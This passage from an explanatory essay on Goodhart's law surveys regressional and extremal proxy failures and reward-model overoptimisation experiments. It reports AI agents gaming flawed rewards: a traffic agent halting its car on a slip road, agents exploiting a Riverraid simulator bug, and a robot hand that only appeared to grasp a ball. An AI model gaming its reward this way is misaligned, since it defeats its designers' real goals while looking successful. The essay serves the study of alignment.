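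Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. They also show in a footnote that it is not enough to assume instead that the error has a light tail and an average of zero at every value of the goal. In their counterexample, the goal V is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is thus exact for the best and worst items and noisy only for the middling ones.

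The paper gives the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. An item with V above 1 has no error, so it passes only if V itself reaches t, and the chance of that shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). A middling item passes if its error is at least t − V. Because the error has a standard deviation of 2, the chance of this shrinks only as e^(−(t−V)²/8), so for high t almost all the items that pass are middling ones. Expanding the square gives a factor of e^(tV/4), so as t rises, the middling items that pass are increasingly those with V close to 1, the top of the middling range. The average V of the items that pass is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100, and it approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

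By the corrected figure, the outcome is not "catastrophic" in the paper's sense, since the selected items are still better than average. But the footnote's main point still holds. If every item had an independent error with a variance of 4, the average value of the selected items would be 2.1 at a threshold of 10 and about 20 at a threshold of 100, and would grow without limit. Making the proxy exact for the best items sounds like an improvement, but it removes any gain beyond 1. Under independence, the best items are selected partly because they are overestimated as often as all the others.

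Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for a bounded goal and normal errors whose spread depends on the goal value. If the spread is greatest at one particular goal value, stricter selection drives the goal to that value, whatever it is, because a wider spread of errors raises the chance of a very high proxy value far more than a better goal value does. If the spread is greatest for bad items, the search does worse than random selection, even though every error distribution is a bell curve. Arbital's ten actions are a small example, since the losing options also had the noisiest estimates.

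In simulations of this case, Gui and colleagues made the errors largest for the worst items and tried six levels of correlation between proxy and goal. In four of the six, the goal had clearly fallen from its peak by N = 512, and in the worst one the result was below random selection. One of the failing proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it still ordered the items fairly well overall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a proxy whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every goal value, but have a heavier tail when the goal value is worse. As selection on this proxy becomes stricter, the expected goal value falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

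Majka and El-Mhamdi studied two forms of dependence. When goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected goal above a high threshold t is approximately

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the goal, so the goal rises without limit if the two are jointly normal and positively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove only for the jointly normal case that dependence does not change the nature of the effect. Their conclusion that this holds whenever both tails are light is too broad, because the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues has light tails throughout.

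The other case combines an exponential goal, whose minimum is 0, with a power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. The expected goal falls to 0 as the threshold t rises, in proportion to 1/t^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter error tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 if b is 3 and by 16 if b is 5, so the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. The weight of the tail largely determines the outcome when errors are independent of the goal, but when they are dependent, one must also know what kind of item tends to have large errors.

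### The measured tails of reward models

The theorems would be useful in practice if engineers knew what kind of tail their proxies have. In AI training, the proxy is often a reward model, which is trained on human or other judgements to score a system's outputs. Kwa and colleagues examined two older and fairly small reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B.

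Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text). Pythia's scores were approximately normal. Starling's were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and an outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with a light one. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to real use. Those scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail.

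Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama would almost never have produced that sequence.

These results are some evidence for light tails, but they have several gaps. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors. If error and goal are independent, a heavy-tailed error would make the scores heavy-tailed too, so it is reasonable to infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores. If they are dependent, heavy tails in the two could in principle cancel out, although Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely. A sample of 16,000 outputs also has about an 85% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one output in 100,000. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than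 10^2000 possible sequences, and two models are a small sample of the proxies that engineers use.

Strictly speaking, no such model can have a heavy tail, because it accepts only a finite number of inputs and so has a highest possible score. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range they actually take. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It estimates the tail separately for each prompt, rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy if many outputs score close to the maximum. Its measurements therefore do not show whether a proxy has rare, enormous errors.

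If someone can check the goal, comparing it with the proxy directly is more informative than measuring the tail of the scores. Gui and colleagues did this for tasks with checkable answers, using public data with 32 responses per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model. The highest-scoring responses were rarely worse than average, and only in code generation. Pools of 32 do not show what happens in much larger ones. They also generated 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly decline for any of them as N grew. When one of them saw only the answers, accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by about six percentage points by N = 256.

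Light tails also do not explain an earlier result. Researchers at OpenAI had found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually makes outputs worse at meeting the goal, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two that Kwa and colleagues tested, or a better search might find heavy tails in those two as well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on the goal, and that whatever gives an output an undeservedly high score also tends to make it worse.

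## How a proxy that fits ordinary cases fails at extreme values

When a proxy's errors depend on the goal, this is often because people compared the proxy with the goal under one set of conditions and optimisation then produced different conditions. The resulting failures are extremal in the narrow sense used here.

Let T be the range of conditions in which someone has compared the proxy with the goal. A failure is extremal if the search for a higher proxy value leads outside T and the relationship between proxy and goal is different there. Leaving T does no harm if the relationship stays the same. A search that stays inside T can still produce a worse result than the proxy predicted because the proxy is noisy, but that failure is regressional.

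Noise and extrapolation call for different precautions. Noise appears in ordinary cases, so anyone who measures enough of them learns how large it is and how far to discount a high score. Extrapolation errors occur outside T, and ordinary cases may contain little or no trace of them. They can also do more damage. Selecting on a proxy with independent noise can at worst return the chooser to the population average, whereas in an extremal failure the goal can fall below its level before optimisation began and keep falling.

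Goodhart's own wording fits the extremal kind better too, because a regressional disappointment leaves the statistical regularity intact.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal failures happen. In what they call model insufficiency, a single relationship between the proxy and the goal holds everywhere, but people have learned only a rough version of it because they had too few observations or preferred a simple measure. In a change of regime, the relationship differs between regions. Later work adds a more specific mechanism, in which the proxy leaves out things the principal values and the optimiser uses them up.

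### A rough fit that holds only nearby

Suppose a farmer wants extra harvest, in tonnes, and judges his progress by the number of bags of fertiliser he has spread, x. Each bag adds about a tonne at first, but too much fertiliser damages the crop:

U = x
V = x − 0.05x²

The error, U − V, is 0.05x². The farmer has only tried amounts up to one bag, where the error is at most 0.05 tonnes.

| Bags spread (the proxy) | Extra harvest (the goal) | Error | Change in the goal per further bag |
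|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | −1 |
| 40 | −40 | 80 | −3 |

The harvest peaks with ten bags. With 20 bags it is the same as with no fertiliser, and with 40 it is 40 tonnes smaller than with none.

If the farmer spreads his trials evenly between zero and one bag, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9999. The normally distributed proxy in the earlier table had a correlation of only 0.71, yet selecting harder on it never lowered the expected goal. A high correlation in ordinary cases therefore does not show how hard one can safely optimise a proxy. Discounting the proxy does not help either. Halving every figure gives the right harvest at ten bags, but the farmer still prefers 40 bags to ten.

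When someone moves away from a known point, a smooth goal changes by its slope times the distance, plus terms in the square and higher powers of the distance. A straight-line proxy captures only the slope, so the remaining terms make up its error. These terms are tiny close to the known point, but they grow faster than the distance. Doubling the distance quadruples a squared term and multiplies a cubed one by eight. Between one bag and 40, the proxy grows 40-fold and the error 1,600-fold. Manheim and Garrabrant point to the same mistake in machine learning, where a modeller leaves out the higher powers because they are small in the observed data, and selection then moves to where they are large.

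A closer fit within the tested range does not correct the prediction at extreme values. The straight line that best fits the harvest between zero and one bag is about 0.95x + 0.008, and it is never wrong by more than 0.01 tonnes in that range. At 40 bags, it still predicts a gain of 38 tonnes.

If each measurement of the harvest has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, the farmer would need about 2,900 trials between zero and one bag before the estimated curvature was typically twice its standard error. With just three trials, at zero, five and ten bags, the estimate would typically be ten times its standard error. Making the range of trials ten times wider improves the precision of the estimate as much as running ten thousand times as many trials.

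The algebra shows that errors grow, but not whether the proxy will overestimate or underestimate the goal. A goal of x + 0.05x² would have fitted the same trials equally well, and the farmer would then have done better than expected. One reason to expect bad surprises more often than good ones is that a search over many options favours overestimates, as in Goodhart's Curse. Another is that many things have a best amount, and getting more of one thing usually means giving up some of another.

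### A change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a change of regime is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. Up to that limit, the reading predicts storm damage well. Suppose the gauge cannot show more than 50 metres per second. A storm of 70 then produces the same reading as a storm of 50, although it presses on a wall with about twice the force, because force grows with the square of wind speed. An engineer looking for the most exposed of a hundred sites will find several with the top reading and cannot tell from the gauges which of them face twice the force.

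A proxy can also fail when the instrument is accurate, because the relationship it relies on can change at extreme values. Near the ground, where friction slows the wind, wind speed generally increases with height. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, the ground has little effect and the relationship between height and wind speed is different. Someone who extrapolated from perfect measurements on a 100-metre mast could be badly wrong about the wind speed at three kilometres.

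In their formal model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. Suppose the threshold is 10, the first constant is 0 and the second is −30. An item with a proxy value of 9 then has a goal value of 9, and an item with a proxy value of 11 has a goal value of −19. The data below the threshold would be the same if the second constant were 0 or +30. The farmer's curve had a small effect on his trial results, which 2,900 measurements could detect, but no number of measurements below this threshold can show what happens above it.

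Demski and Garrabrant find extremal Goodhart "especially scary" because the proxy can break down abruptly, with little or no warning, and weak optimisation may never expose the failure.

The Bayesian remedy for regressional Goodhart works here in principle, but it depends more on the prior. Suppose the farmer has read that fertiliser may harm crops. He gives probability q to the curve in the table and 1 − q to a straight line on which every bag adds a tonne. His expected harvest is then x − 0.05qx², which is highest at 10/q bags. If q is 50%, he spreads 20 bags, expects ten tonnes and gets none. If q is 10%, he spreads 100 bags, expects 50 tonnes and loses 400. He gains only if he already thought the curve more likely than not, and a few trials below one bag will barely change his mind.

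This farmer at least had the true curve on his list. Demski and Garrabrant worry more about realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the possibilities the prior covers. They doubt that a prior can withstand a search for proposals that score well under it, a doubt also raised on Arbital. They add that human judgement would not be trustworthy under such conditions either, so an AI system whose value judgements perfectly matched a person's would still have the problem.

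### A boundary on what is possible

When Garrabrant first described the four mechanisms, he illustrated the extremal one with an example where the proxy and the goal are correlated, normally distributed variables, but only points within a fixed distance of the centre are possible.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both standard deviations are 1 and the distance is 3, so that U² + V² must be less than 9. The boundary hardly matters for proxy values up to about 1.5, and the goal there averages 0.8 times the proxy. The average goal peaks at about 1.45 when the proxy is 2.1. It then falls to 1.3 at a proxy value of 2.5, 0.85 at 2.8 and 0 at 3, because points with a proxy value near 3 must have a goal value near 0. About one draw in 130 has a proxy value above 2.1, and about one in 90,000 is above 2.8. Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy value therefore works well with a hundred candidates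 but noticeably worse with a hundred thousand.

Readers have disagreed about whether Lewis's "tails come apart" is an example of extremal Goodhart, since his oval cloud of points looks much like Garrabrant's disc. Garrabrant replied that an oval cloud produces Lewis's effect even without a boundary, and that adding a boundary produces a different effect, in which optimisation works against the goal instead of merely missing the best item.

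The effect therefore seems regressional under Lewis's statistical explanation. If his hidden trade-offs are the cause, the goal peaks and then declines, like the farmer's harvest, and the failure is extremal. Either cause can produce the same scatter plot, and telling them apart requires checking whether the average goal keeps rising at the top of the proxy's range.

Garrabrant simply assumes his boundary. In practice, limited time, money or attention often creates one.

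### Goods that the proxy leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when an objective covers only some of the variables that matter, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this informal argument into a mathematical model.

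In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes. The principal's utility, which is the goal V here, rises with each attribute. A cost function also rises with each attribute, and a state is possible only if its cost is within a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. An optimiser changes the world gradually, always within the budget, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path it takes.

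They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad. Whether it is bad depends on how much the attributes missing from the proxy are worth and how low they can go.

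#### A recommender with four attributes

Their illustration is a system that chooses posts or videos for users. The designer's goal is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

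Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with a simple chronological ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. Let the starting values be 1, 1, 7 and 7. Their squares add up to exactly 100, so the system has no slack and can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If it raises revenue and engagement equally, and takes equally from diversity and well-being, the values change as follows:

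| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the budget allows, with most of the gain coming early. It then drops to 14.1, mostly near the end. The final step in the table raises the proxy by 1% and lowers utility by nearly two units.

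Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why utility rises and then falls using sensitivity, the amount of utility that an attribute yields per unit of cost. Here an attribute's cost is the square of its value, so each further unit uses more of the budget, and its sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, moving a little of the budget from diversity to revenue gains seven times as much utility as it loses. When both values are 5, the gain and the loss are equal. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, the same move loses seven times as much utility as it gains, but it still raises the proxy.

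The model has no measurement noise. In the early steps the proxy and the goal rise together, so a designer who tested the proxy then would have found that it worked. The proxy fails later because the two attributes she did not measure, which were plentiful during her test, have become scarce. The model gives a reason why the relationship between a proxy and a goal so often bends downwards, as in the farmer's case.

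Whether optimisation raises or lowers utility depends on the starting point as well as the proxy. From values of 1, 1, 1 and 9.8, which also use the whole budget, utility starts at 12.8 and the same optimisation ends at 14.1. The result also depends on how many attributes the proxy measures. If it adds up any J attributes, utility ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. A designer who found a way to measure a third attribute would therefore end up above her starting value of 16, even with the fourth at zero.

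### How large the loss can be

Since no attribute can fall below zero, utility in the example can never be negative. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It uses compactness, which for sets of this kind means that the set includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. The relevant set contains all the states that fit the budget and reach at least a chosen level of utility, ignoring the lower bounds for now. If this set is compact for every level, however low, then changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.

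According to the theorem, the condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, optimisation can make utility arbitrarily low. For any level of utility, any proxy of the kind described and any attribute it leaves out, optimisation eventually takes utility to that level or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

To see why, take −1,000 as the utility level. Because the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, the proxy has a highest value within it. From the state with that value, the optimiser can reduce the missing attribute a little further and use what that frees up to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy is then higher than in any state with a utility of at least −1,000, so an optimiser that maximises the proxy must end in a state with a utility below −1,000. The same argument works for −1,000,000, as long as the missing attribute can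 always be reduced further.

The condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, each added unit of an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and an attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity falls because people value further increases less, further increases cost more, or both.

The qualification about lower bounds matters because a lower bound on a neglected attribute limits how much of it can be lost. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, using two attributes, such as happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, a state is possible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a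 total of 4.25. Someone who began with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but someone who began with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth says of the second case that "the lower bound rescues us".

If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise by only another 0.07, to 4.32, and total utility would be −5.7. With beauty at −100, total utility would be −95.7. The optimiser would still make both exchanges, because each raises happiness slightly and the proxy gives beauty no weight.

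The recommender cannot show losses of this kind, even with lower bounds far below zero. The square of −5 is 25, so making well-being negative would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the optimiser would stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a cost function that rises with every attribute everywhere, but a sum of squares does so only above zero. They present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it illustrates a goal that rises and then falls by a limited amount. Unlimited loss requires both a cost function like Neth's and lower bounds that are very low or absent.

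Diversity of content presumably has a floor, since a feed cannot be less varied than the same post repeated. But suffering, debt and pollution can grow very large, and a model would represent them as attributes with very low floors. How much harm Theorem 2 predicts for a proxy therefore depends on what the proxy omits.

A proxy can sometimes omit part of the goal without doing harm. In another of Neth's examples, the cost is x + y, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so raising the proxy this way always raises utility. The condition in Theorem 2 is not met because the trade-off never worsens.

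### What the model assumes

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, also released the referees' reports. One referee thought that the results depended largely on the assumptions of strict increase and that a casual reader might overestimate what the theorems showed. The referee restated Theorem 2 as the near-truism that moving arbitrarily far must cause unlimited harm unless there is some way to move arbitrarily far without causing unlimited harm. The referee still saw value in turning intuitions into theorems, and raised the paper's score after the authors agreed to simplify the model.

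Another referee objected that the model assumes an AI that can perform any task, while engineers build systems for specific tasks and test their objectives. But the mechanism needs only an optimiser that can affect something its objective leaves out, and a ranking algorithm can crowd out varied content without any other ability. The referee's point about testing is stronger. In the table, an engineer who could observe utility would stop at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can replace the proxy in time can do much better than one who sets it once.

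Neth also objects that compactness is the wrong condition for Theorem 2. It is too weak because, without low bounds, it does not guarantee that utility falls below its starting level. It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor. In the happiness and beauty example, suppose an S-shaped curve maps x + y to values between 0 and 1. The curve keeps the order of the states, so it changes neither the best state nor the lopsided state that the proxy leads to. Relabelling the scale in this way should not affect whether a proxy counts as harmful, yet the compactness condition now fails because utility cannot fall below 0.

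He proposes two replacements that rely only on Theorem 1. "Minimal Balance" holds if, in every best possible state, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. "Actual Balance", a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then leave the principal worse off than if nobody had optimised.

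Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. Its members might be right to write slightly less significant papers if they could publish many more of them. But no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all, so a department that keeps maximising its count will end up worse off than when it started.

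The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state has all four attributes at 5. It does not satisfy Actual Balance. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.8, utility is 17.3, above the starting value of 16, and the same is true with diversity at zero instead. Optimising the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, so Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. Under Theorem 1, optimisation drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum together, so a loss follows if every state with all of them at the minimum is worse than the starting point. In the recommender, the best such state has a utility of 14.1.

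Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The first compares the final state with the best possible state, which gives 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 for the recommender. This is the most the designer should be willing to give up to learn the true goal and maximise it instead. The second compares the final state with the starting point, which gives 16 − 14.1 = 1.9. A proxy can do badly on the first measure and well on the second, as it does for someone who begins with 2 units each of happiness and beauty.

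Theorem 1 also applies to some proxies that share no attribute with the goal, because its proof does not use the principal's utility. Suppose the goal depends only on x and the proxy only on y, and the designer chose y because it usually occurs with x. If both draw on the same budget, the optimiser reduces x to its minimum so that more of the budget can go to y. Neth suggests this as one explanation of why correlations vanish under optimisation pressure.

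### Gains without trade-offs

A more basic objection is to the cost function. In the model, increasing any attribute always adds to the cost and never makes another attribute less costly to increase. But many things people value support each other. Contented users may stay longer and bring in more revenue, and healthy workers produce more. Because the model rules out such gains from the start, it is hardly surprising that optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy omits.

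The objection weakens the argument but does not refute all of it. The model allows improvements without sacrifice while some of the budget is unspent. Hard optimisation uses up all of these improvements, after which the optimiser can only exchange one thing for another. But mutual support changes which exchanges are worth making, even for an optimiser that maximises only the proxy.

Suppose utility is A + D, where A is revenue and D is well-being. If A² + D² can be at most 100, maximising revenue gives A = 10 and D = 0, and utility is 10 out of a possible 14.1. If each instead makes the other easier to increase, so that the limit applies to A² + D² − AD, maximising revenue gives A = 11.5 and D = 5.8, because lowering well-being any further would also lower the revenue attainable. Utility is then 17.3 out of a possible 20, which is reached when both are 10. Maximising revenue still reduces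 utility from its best value, but by 13% instead of 29%, and well-being stays far above its minimum. Theorem 1 no longer applies, since raising well-being from zero now reduces A² + D² − AD.

The damage that optimising a proxy can do therefore depends on whether what the proxy omits is an input to the things it measures or competes with those things for the same resources. The theorems also describe only the end of the process, and Neth points out that they give no rate of change without further assumptions about the optimiser's path. On the path in the recommender table, the goal's value starts to fall when the proxy reaches 71% of its maximum. A different budget or starting point would make the fall start earlier or later, and an observer couldn't locate that point from the proxy's value alone.

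## What happens when AI systems are optimised against a proxy

To find where a goal starts to fall, an experimenter has to keep measuring it as optimisation raises the proxy. For language models the goal is usually human approval, and collecting enough human judgements to measure it throughout optimisation costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) solved this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the humans with a model.

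### A gold model in place of human judges

Reward models usually learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a rough measure of its size). They defined the goal as this model's score, which they called the "gold" score. In each of 100,000 pairs, they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one.

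The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. The curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

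best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, in standard deviations, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α is the rate of the early gain and β is how fast further optimisation erodes it.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and is still 1.16 with 60,000. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion candidates, so best-of-N is too weak an optimiser to do the worst damage in practice. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Its formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

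Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. This is much more convincing than a good fit to the data they used to choose the formula.

Larger proxies had a lower β, and the change was smooth enough to predict. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all proxy sizes, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the large proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the result substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

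The gold score of a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The more capable model therefore did not seem to find the proxy's faults sooner. It gained less than the smaller model because it started from a better level. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

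Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so engineers cannot assume that a divergence that is safe with one method is safe with the other. Penalising divergence during training did no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the settings they used.

### Reading the curves

Regressional Goodhart with independent, normal errors can explain why the gold score rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower rise (reflected in α) to regressional Goodhart and the fall (reflected in β) mostly to extremal Goodhart.

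Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some length the extra words stop helping. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warn that the curves may no longer hold for models that can.

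Extremal Goodhart is a plausible explanation, but it is inferred from the shape of a curve. Independent errors with a heavy tail could also make performance on the goal rise and then fall, though never below its starting level. A drop below that level would be better evidence of extrapolation failure, and both fitted formulas predict such a drop when the divergence is high enough.

The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people approve of and what they want. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model standing in for the human judges would also have scored this behaviour highly.

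### How often the goal falls, and why

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated worlds small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly. These included grids, worlds with a cliff, trees and random networks of states. In each world they drew two reward functions at random and took one as the goal. They blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, some close to the goal and some far from it.

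In 19.3% of 30,400 results, performance on the goal rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. This figure includes small falls and depends on the mix of worlds, so it does not estimate how often the pattern occurs in AI systems in general. But a wrong reward function does not always cause a fall. In about four out of five cases, full optimisation did at least as well on the goal as stopping at any earlier point.

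The explanation is geometric. We can represent an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The behaviours possible in a given world form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

Suppose a cleaning robot can spend a share x of its battery on sweeping and a share y on polishing, where x + y is at most 1. The proxy is x + 2y and the goal is 2x + y, so the designer has swapped the weights. Starting with x and y at zero, the robot changes them in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two units of polishing for each unit of sweeping. Once x + y reaches 1, it can raise the proxy only by giving up sweeping for polishing.

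| Stage | Sweeping | Polishing | Proxy | Goal 2x + y | Other goal −0.4x + 2.2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery fully used | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The goal rises with the proxy until the robot reaches the limit, then falls. The failure is extremal in the narrow sense, because the relationship between proxy and goal changes at the boundary, as in Garrabrant's disc. There is no noise in this example, and the robot is not cheating. A proxy that points in nearly the same direction as the goal is less likely to cause such a fall.

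A designer who knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ can use this geometry to decide when to stop. She divides the proxy's gain per unit of movement by its gain per unit in the steepest direction, and stops when the ratio falls below sin θ. In the example, the angle is 37° and its sine is 0.6. The ratio is 1 until the battery is fully used and 0.32 afterwards, so the rule stops the robot at the peak of the goal.

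The last column shows how much reward the designer can lose by being this cautious. The second goal is at the same angle to the proxy, so she cannot tell from θ which of the two is hers. If it is the second, stopping gives her 1.33 instead of 2.2, a loss of 39%. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If the designer underestimates the angle, the fall can be as bad as without the rule.

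### Abrupt drops in more capable agents

The agents in those worlds optimise almost perfectly, but trained agents differ in ability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, performance on the true goal fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of those.

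In one traffic task, an agent controls a car joining a motorway. The goal includes short journey times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which let the others drive on at full speed.

Invented figures show how this raises the proxy, average speed. If 20 cars each cover 3 km at 27 metres per second, a journey takes 111 seconds. If one car stays on the slip road, the other 19 can drive at 30 metres per second and finish in 100 seconds. The average speed rises to 28.5 metres per second. But if the stopped car takes 20 minutes to complete its journey, the average journey time rises to 155 seconds. The stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount because its speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time has no upper limit.

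In the epidemic simulation, one proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but raised the political cost.

In both tasks, the proxy roughly matched the goal for the way small networks behaved, but larger networks found a different kind of behaviour. Both cases are extrapolation failures. They also support Demski and Garrabrant's worry that a proxy can fail without warning, since an engineer who tested only the smaller networks would not have expected the drop.

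Other kinds of ability mattered besides size. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic agent finer control over its car, the proxy score hardly changed, but performance on the true goal fell. Better infection data had a similar, weaker effect in the epidemic simulation. In both cases, someone watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

Performance on the goal fell for only one of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. It fell for three of the four that measured something different from the goal, and for the one that covered only part of the road network. Nine proxies are too few to support a general rule, and the robot example shows that wrong weights can be enough to make performance fall. Pan and colleagues also designed the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine is not a typical failure rate.

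In one Riverraid task, larger networks did not do worse on the goal. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew so well that they survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints, so their skill raised both the proxy and the game score.

Some agents in that task exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. Nothing suggests that the agents understood it as a bug, since trial and error is enough to find one that increases reward.

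### Newer language models

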